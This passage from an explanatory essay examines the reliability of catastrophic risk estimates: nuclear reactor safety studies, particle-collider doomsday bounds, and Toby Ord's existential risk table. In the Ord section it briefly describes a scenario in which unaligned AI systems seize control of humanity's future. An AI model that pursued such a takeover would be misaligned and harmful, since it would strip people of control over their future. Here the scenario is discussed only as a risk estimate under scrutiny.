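In January 1975, under a reform passed by Congress, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work. It also published the final study. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television discussion *Nuclear Reactors* that supporters had used the study improperly to help pass the Price-Anderson law. That law limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. At Udall's urging, the NRC appointed a seven-member review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included past critics and past defenders of the study.

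In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) described the study as a conscientious and honest effort with a sound method. They recommended that the NRC use fault trees and event trees much more widely. But they could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the error bounds. They thought error bounds of a factor of five were too narrow but did not have time to work out better ones.

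Their clearest example of a bad calculation concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators insert them. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred disables all three, the answer is one in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

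√(1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/1,000,000,000

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher. The evidence did not favour either kind of average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have reported bounds instead of a single number.

The panel accepted the use of credences, provided that analysts had relevant experience and labelled their opinions as opinions. Lewis and colleagues considered subjective probabilities necessary to the study and pointed out that the betting odds on racehorses, which are opinions, match the results well over many races. They were most wary of judgements about events that nobody had any experience of, such as the rupture of a reactor's main steel vessel.

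A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed another weakness in the study. It disabled several safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent, and the study had not included fire among the important causes of accidents. Rasmussen's team later calculated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because the air tank they shared ran out, but the team treated their failure as a random event in part of this calculation. The panel remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

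Other errors made the estimated risk too high. The study gave operators little credit for improvising, although staff at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor that way. Many of its inputs also reflected regulators' habit of assuming the worst. Lewis and colleagues could not say how far the two kinds of error cancelled out. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. That experience was several hundred reactor-years without a melt, far too little to confirm a figure of 1 in 20,000.

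The panel criticized the executive summary most harshly, saying that it described the study poorly and had a soothing tone. Reviewers of the draft had often asked the team to label the deaths as "early", but the team had not done so.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the panel's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the study's method. Staff could use the figures to compare designs or rank accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

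The number seems to have mattered more in public argument than in engineering decisions. The NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent a licensing appeal board a survey in which the NRC's staff found many mentions of the study but few cases in which it had played a substantive role. The staff thought only three needed another look. They also found that the NRC had not properly explained the study's uncertainties in most of its correspondence about it.

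### Three Mile Island and the industry's reply

About two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

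The best argument for the study is that listing failures and giving each a number revealed dangers that experts had underrated, even though the total was unreliable. A ranking of dangers can still be right when errors affect all of them equally, but other errors can change it, and the panel was unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little to the risk.

After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page *The Reactor Safety Study*, by 1982 the method was important to licensing reviews, new designs and inspection priorities. The commission later updated and extended the 1975 results in a study to support policy on severe accidents, and in 1989 it appointed an international committee to review that study.

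Some in the industry thought the original figures were too pessimistic. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, published a comparison of its own reviews with the Lewis panel's, and the two agreed on most issues. But EPRI concluded that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and, if too low, were low by a factor of less than 4. It also agreed with the critics that the study understated its uncertainty, finding the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

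Three Mile Island is evidence against EPRI's central estimate of the chance of a core melt, which was roughly 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, a twelfth of the study's 1 in 20,000. The panel had used a total of 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with reactors of the relevant types. Over that many reactor-years, the chance of a core melt would be about 3% on the study's estimate and about 0.3% on EPRI's. One accident cannot settle which estimate is right, but it favours the study's by about twelve to one. The accident also suggests that the study overestimated the consequences of a melt. The study predicted that the containment would eventually fail after a full core melt, whereas at Three Mile Island about half the core melted, the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

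### One in a million against one in 4,000

Stirling writes that models used in regulation for many years implied fewer than one large release of radioactivity per 1,000,000 years for a given reactor. He counts four reactors that had such releases, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, and concludes that the actual rate is more than one per 4,000 reactor-years.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The world's power reactors had run for about 18,000 reactor-years by 2019, so four releases make one per 4,500 reactor-years. But Stirling does not name the models. The figure of one in a million matches the AEC's 1957 poll and an informal goal that AEC staff later set for major accidents, but it was not the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for a core melt. The study's closest equivalent to a large release is an accident that would force people to leave 20 square miles. The Nuclear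 Regulatory Commission put the chance of that at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The type of reactor matters too. Rasmussen's team assessed American pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the reaction and lacked a Western-style containment building. The Fukushima reactors were boiling-water reactors of American design, so they are a fairer test of the study, although they were in Japan and melted down 36 years after it appeared. Three Mile Island counts as a core melt but not as a large release.

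| What is counted | Estimate per reactor-year | World record to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large release, all reactor types | 1 in 1,000,000 (models Stirling describes) | 4 reactors, 1 in 4,500 |
| Large release, the study's two types | 1 in 100,000 | 3 reactors, at least 1 in 6,000 |
| Core melt, the study's two types | 1 in 20,000 | 4 reactors, at least 1 in 4,500 |

The last two rates are minimums because the 18,000 reactor-years include other types of reactor. Among the US reactors the study was about, there has been one core melt in about 4,500 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island. So core melts have been at least four times as frequent as the study's central estimate, close to the upper end of the range it gave. Large releases have been at least seventeen times as frequent as estimated, well outside that range.

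These ratios overstate the evidence, because the three Fukushima reactors melted after a single tsunami. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the shared causes that plants should guard against. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there were two core-melt accidents where the study's figure predicts about 0.9, a result that chance alone would produce about a fifth of the time. There was one large release where the study predicts 0.18, which would happen by chance about one time in six. A rate of one in a million gives less than a 2% chance of any large release in 18,000 reactor-years, yet one occurred even without counting Chernobyl. Stirling's comparison is therefore strong evidence against one in a million, but only weak evidence against the core-melt figure that Rasmussen's team calculated.

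## The chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth

Unlike Rasmussen's team, which could look up how often valves stick, the physicists who assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 1999 had no failure rates to start from, because they were asking whether unknown physics might destroy the planet. They looked instead for places where comparable collisions had already happened naturally.

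RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Shortly before it opened, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine would make particles called strangelets, though he thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The press reported the story anyway, and the laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

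### The three scenarios

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) calculated in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole.

Vacuum decay was harder to rule out by theory. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

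They gave most attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks. Ordinary nuclei are made of the lighter "up" and "down" quarks, but some theorists have suggested that matter with many strange quarks might be more stable. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) estimated that such a strangelet could turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

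A particle collider could destroy the Earth by making strange matter only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump's stable charge is negative. Busza and colleagues considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone ruled out a disaster, but they still looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

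### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei with at least as much energy as RHIC's. If their collisions could trigger vacuum decay, one would have done so long ago. Drawing on a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the committee put the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay below about 2 in 10²⁶.

For strangelets they turned to the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. If it has survived N collisions like RHIC's, the chance of disaster in each one is probably no more than about 1/N, so:

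chance of disaster at RHIC < collisions at RHIC ÷ equivalent collisions on the Moon

Cosmic-ray iron has hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times. But a strangelet made there would be moving fast and would usually break up before it stopped. In its revised report, the committee therefore counted only one collision in a million, or 10²². It expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by those counted on the Moon gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion.

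This calculation treats iron as a substitute for gold, and lower-energy collisions as a substitute for RHIC's. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the bound rises to one in 100,000. If one nucleus must also be about as heavy as gold, the Moon provides no bound.

Dar and colleagues had found another gap. Two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, but a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and be torn apart. So they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star containing one would eventually explode. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. From this limit, they calculated an upper bound of one in 50 million on the probability that RHIC would destroy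 the Earth during its ten years of operation.

This argument works only if strangelets last for the millions of years that a star takes to form. A strangelet that decayed after a second would disappear harmlessly in space but would have time to start growing in a laboratory. Busza and colleagues called this possibility highly contrived, but conceded that under worst-case assumptions observation alone gave no fully satisfactory bound.

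In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) argued that every such bound rests on theoretical assumptions, so anyone who claims a bound of one in 50 million must be about that confident in the assumptions. Neither group had tried to show that it had that much confidence in its own.

### Who decides what is safe?

At the bound Dar and colleagues calculated, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years. But they called the bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for that long. In the first version of its report, Busza's committee wrote that two of its weaker bounds, equivalent to one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, left "a comfortable margin of error".

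Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bounds by the number of people alive. For the supernova bound:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 people = 120 expected deaths

The table does the same for the other published bounds, using the committee's revised figures for the Moon.

| Basis of the bound | Chance of disaster in ten years is below | Expected deaths at the bound |
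|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | no bound | no bound |
| Supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

These figures are upper limits on expected deaths, not forecasts. Kent stressed that a bound is the largest risk the evidence allows, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who calls a bound reassuring by itself must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain deaths of the expected number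 of people. De Rújula called multiplying the bound by the world's population "absurd".

Whether the supernova bound of two in a billion per year is low enough depends on the standard. Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. The bound narrowly fails this test. British rules on radioactive waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, that limit becomes one in 10¹⁵ per year, and the bound is two million times too high. Kent's rough allowance for future generations lowers the limit to one in 10²².

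People can reject all of these standards. Kent saw no reason why a natural danger should make an avoidable one acceptable, and conceded that the strictest limits might be too strict if RHIC's discoveries had a small chance of saving many lives. Measurements of cosmic rays cannot settle such questions, which are cases of ambiguity in Stirling's sense. The physicists had called their bounds safe without saying what standard they used or why the public should accept it. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and said that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. By then the US government had approved the experiments, based partly, as Kent understood it, on the original version.

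### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a bound on the risk that everyone accepts as low enough assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how the estimated probability of catastrophe changes if that reasoning might be wrong.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways:

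P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

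P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The second term is about a thousand times larger than the first. If the physicists lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

The correction matters most for tiny probabilities, because almost any doubt about the argument for them pushes them up. If doubt added one in 100,000 to a 10% estimate, the estimate would barely change, and doubt about an argument for a very high probability would lower that probability. So the formula gives no general reason to think that estimates of AI catastrophe are too low.

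Ord and colleagues cited some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals attract. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

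About five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, since observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They offered a corrected argument, based partly on how late the Earth formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

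Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. The objection works for strangelets and black holes but is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop later planets from forming. Vacuum decay was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the Earth's age.

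### Where a value for P(X|not A) could come from

Ord and colleagues admitted that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest part to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful successor to RHIC, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

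Past failures are little help in estimating this chance, because nobody would have survived to record one that destroyed the Earth. A better starting point is how plausible the disaster seemed before anyone wrote the safety argument. For strangelets, this means estimating the probabilities of the four conditions that Busza's committee listed. But those estimates rely on the theory of quarks, so if the safety argument fails because that theory is flawed, the estimates may be wrong too.

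P(X|not A) also depends on what counts as a flaw. Most errors in papers don't change the conclusion. If P(not A) is estimated from retraction rates or the frequency of arithmetic mistakes, P(X|not A) must average over these harmless cases, which makes it much smaller than if "flawed" means that physicists have misunderstood how matter behaves. Ord and colleagues require only that a theory be adequate for its purpose, but much of their evidence on error rates covers mistakes of every kind. Multiplying a high rate of minor errors by the probability of catastrophe given a serious one would exaggerate the risk.

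If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, then setting P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, at 1% gives 6,500 expected deaths from the LHC. Setting it at one in a billion gives less than a thousandth of a death. No data can settle which value is right, so this is uncertainty in the strict sense. The formula shows exactly where that uncertainty enters the calculation but does not reduce it.

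### Two replies to the formula

A second safety argument can reduce the problem, because two arguments are far less likely to both fail than one is to fail, unless they share a weakness. Kent had warned of such a weakness at RHIC, where the bounds from the Moon and stars relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case.

Critics also object that the formula would forbid almost anything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, and a large enough catastrophe outweighs any probability above zero. Ord and colleagues answer that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer is convincing for pencils but harder to apply to colliders, because people have described ways a collider could cause a catastrophe, and someone has to judge when a mechanism is plausible enough to count. *Big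 Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a similar objection to warnings about AI fails because the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

### The review for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* came out in June 2008, a few months before Ord and colleagues' paper, so it could not address the formula directly, but it did deal with several of the earlier weaknesses. In it, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They also considered what would happen if slow-moving products behaved differently.

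By then black holes were the main worry. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's 1999 dismissal of the risk. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.

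The review relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which considers what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays, without visible harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge but not evaporate. Both processes depend on similar quantum principles. This link strengthens the case for safety, because an error about evaporation would probably mean that the black holes kept their charge too.

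Giddings and Mangano then assumed that stable, neutral black holes existed anyway. The danger depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, but astronomers can still see these dense, burnt-out stars. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest plausible rate in white dwarfs.

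When Ellis and colleagues assessed the risk from strangelets, they had data that did not exist in 1999. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, and the model that described its gold collisions also described these. This supported the use of iron in the Moon argument. The collisions were also so hot that the reviewers compared making a strangelet in them to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's results strengthened the case that the LHC was safe, but they were not available when the decision to switch on RHIC was made.

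Ord and colleagues praised the review's layered argument about black holes but said the review should not be treated as final. The review set no limit on acceptable risk. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, though Kent had urged that such debates include experts with no stake in the experiment. Physicists have continued to use the layered argument. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied it to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

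Ellis and colleagues gave no probability of disaster and concluded that the collisions presented "no conceivable danger". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, one of Ellis's co-authors, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That can only be a value for P(X|A), because no one can be that sure of having made no mistake. The layered arguments are good evidence that the LHC is safe, but they do not justify a number that small.

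## Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe this century

In 2008 Ord and colleagues warned that a tiny probability of disaster is only as reliable as the argument behind it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord published much larger probabilities of his own. He gave one for each major threat to humanity's future that he could identify and one for unidentified threats. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six.

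### The table and its margins

Ord uses the wider definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figures include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The first two columns below give his estimates, and the third describes the main evidence for each.

| Cause | Chance in the next century | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Sky surveys, craters |
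| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Geological record |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Astronomy |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | The above, and humanity's survival so far |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, climate models |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Past pandemics, judgement |
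| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement, past accidents and weapons programmes |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| **All human-caused risks** | **1 in 6** | |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | |

"Other human-caused risks" include nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and radical scientific experiments. If the threats are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

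9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 0.997 (the smaller risks) ≈ 0.82

Ord's estimates for the individual risks combine to about an 18% chance of existential catastrophe this century, close to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and the four largest risk categories, including AI, make up about 98%. Natural risks, which have the best physical evidence, contribute about 0.05% of the total.

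Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower, so the AI figure could be anything from 3% to 30%. If every estimate were three times too high, the total would be about 6%, and if every estimate were three times too low, it would be about 47%. The errors would all go the same way only if they had a common cause. Because one person made all the estimates, a general tendency to optimism or pessimism could be such a cause.

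The figures also depend on what Ord assumed people would do. Risk analysts often assume business as usual, meaning that people keep working to reduce a risk about as hard as they do now, but Ord expected people to respond to the growing danger and lowered his figures accordingly. He compared business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets, which would make the total one in three, and said he expected humanity to remove one of them in time. Assuming business as usual would therefore double Ord's total without any change in his beliefs about viruses or AI. A government cannot infer from "one in six" how much its own efforts would achieve, because Ord has already counted some of them. By describing both cases he came close to the conditional advice that Stirling recommends, although headlines featured the one-in-six figure.

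### Earlier figures and Ord's update

Earlier writers had published overall estimates, but for different events and periods than Ord's. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30%, which is 7% per century at a constant rate. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) reports that in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave "our present civilization" no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Rees's 50% does not contradict Ord's 17%, because a civilisation could end without humanity dying out or losing its potential.

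The closest precedent is a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" because of likely cognitive biases. People who attend a conference on catastrophe may also be more worried than other experts.

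These figures are not independent. Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or nearly 10% per century. Rowe and Beard think Rees strongly influenced this choice. They add that Stern wanted the highest defensible rate for discounting the welfare of future people and was not trying to predict extinction. Researchers nevertheless widely cite his figure as an estimate of extinction risk.

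In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed four of his estimates but gave no new numbers. He said the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because countries were on course to emit less than in the worst scenarios and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He said the nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the weakening of arms control. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction in the overall risk.

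In the book Ord had focused on AI agents that pursue goals against human opposition, like the game-playing programs that were then the leading systems. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, and Ord said that scenario no longer applied directly because they are not inherently agents. He also thought that competition between large companies had made the danger worse and that government interest had improved the situation. Readers could not tell from the unchanged "1 in 10" that so much of the reasoning behind it had changed.

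### Natural risks and the survival record

The argument about natural risks is the most rigorous in the table. Ord explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of ending humanity in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be:

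0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

If the natural risk were 1% per century, humanity would have had about a two in a billion chance of surviving this long, so the risk is almost certainly far below 1%. But at a risk of one in 2,000 per century, the chance of survival would have been 37%, so humanity's record alone cannot establish a figure as low as one in 10,000. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites a calculation by Ord and two co-authors that uses the longer record of the whole genus *Homo* and puts the risk below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century.

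Both calculations cover undiscovered natural hazards, because humanity has survived those too. The survival record therefore limits how much risk we could be missing through ignorance of natural hazards. One objection is that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier societies were not. The record is also better evidence about extinction than about permanent collapse or dystopia.

### Why asteroid estimates differ

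The data scientist Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, contrasted Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids with the estimate of one in 300 million from Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*. The two estimates describe different events.

Salotti considered only objects about 100 kilometres wide, which would heat the planet's surface enough to kill almost everything. From craters on the Moon, he estimated that such an object hits the Earth between 0.03 and 0.37 times per billion years. The lower rate is about one in 300 million per century. But astronomers know of no asteroid that large near the Earth today, so his estimate for the next century is far lower. He thought the greatest remaining danger was a giant comet arriving with only a few years' warning.

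| Event | Chance per century | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid over 1 km wide hits the Earth | 1 in 120,000 (next century) | Ord |
| An asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 (next century) | Ord |
| A 100 km object hits the Earth | 1 in 27 million to 1 in 330 million (long-run average) | Salotti |
| A 100 km comet hits the Earth and causes extinction | 1 in 450 billion (next century) | Salotti |

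Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, separates two questions that help to explain the gap:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that the event is severe enough

Astronomers can answer the first question fairly well for asteroids. If one impact in eight by an asteroid over a kilometre wide ended humanity's prospects, the risk would be 1/120,000 × 1/8, or about one in a million. The one-in-eight figure is inferred from Ord's figures by assuming that comets add nothing, and no impact record could confirm it. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Ord thinks that a 10-kilometre asteroid like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs would carry a high risk of extinction, although humanity might survive, while Salotti expects that some people would survive. They disagree mainly about how well people could cope with years of darkness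 and failed harvests. The estimate for even the best-measured threat in the table therefore includes a judgement about an event that no human society has experienced.

### Estimates with no record behind them

Ord's main argument about engineered pandemics is that a weapons programme or a murderous cult might try to make a germ that kills as many people as possible, whereas natural selection favours germs that spread, which need not kill their hosts. This is a good reason to think that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, but it does not establish the 300-fold difference that the table implies.

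The AI figure is a credence with two parts. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he thought there was a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Dividing the estimate makes it easier to challenge. A reader who is almost certain that such AI will arrive, but accepts Ord's 20%, should raise the AI estimate to nearly 20% and the total to about 27%. But the 20% has no track record behind it, and its scope is unclear. Ord's main scenario is an AI system that seizes control. He also mentions a slow transfer of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of AI, but doesn't say to what extent his one-in-ten estimate includes them.

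The line for unforeseen risks puts a probability on ignorance in Stirling's sense, since the outcomes it covers are by definition missing from the list. Ord had some reason to include it, because a similar table made in 1920 would have omitted nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people had discovered many of the known threats only in the past century and that he saw no particular sign of such discoveries ending. Leaving the line out would have treated the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe as zero. Rasmussen's team came close to that mistake when it judged its list of reactor accidents nearly complete.

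No evidence favours Ord's estimate of one in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity over one in 300. Humanity's survival so far is little help, because people have had the power to destroy civilisation only since about 1945. Even if the risk from human activity were 50% per century, humanity would have had about a 60% chance of surviving the next 75 years. The estimate can still serve as an allowance for the unexpected, like a builder's allowance for unexpected costs, but a builder can set the allowance from past overruns and Ord has no comparable record. Because no one can fund a specific defence against a hazard that nobody has identified, the estimate can only support the general measures that Stirling recommends for ignorance.

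### What counts as lost potential

Anyone who estimates the chance that humanity will lose its potential must decide what that potential is. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers several definitions of existential catastrophe based on extinction, lost value and lost potential. The simplest, that an existential catastrophe is human extinction, fails partly because humanity will inevitably die out one day.

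In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first circulated in 2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions build one group's values into the measurement of risk. They call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count creating more happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the far future.

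The problem is clearest in Bostrom's definition, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. If people lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years but never made another major technological advance, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

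Ord defines humanity's potential more openly, as the full set of futures available to it. He proposes that people first make themselves safe and then decide together which future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know they are safe until they know what they are protecting. They also object that Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe but does not explain why someone who values freedom or equality more than technology should agree.

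A made-up example shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose that an analyst holds these credences about humanity's condition after the next century:

- a 2% chance that humanity is extinct
- a 3% chance that the survivors of a collapse will live by foraging for as long as humanity lasts
- a 4% chance that a world tyranny has taken power and will never end
- a 10% chance that people live well but their technology will never advance again
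- an 81% chance that none of these has happened

| Definition of existential catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Extinction or permanent tyranny | 6% (about 1 in 17) |
| Extinction, permanent tyranny or permanent collapse (as in Ord's definition) | 9% (about 1 in 11) |
| All of these, or permanent technological stagnation (as in Bostrom's) | 19% (about 1 in 5) |

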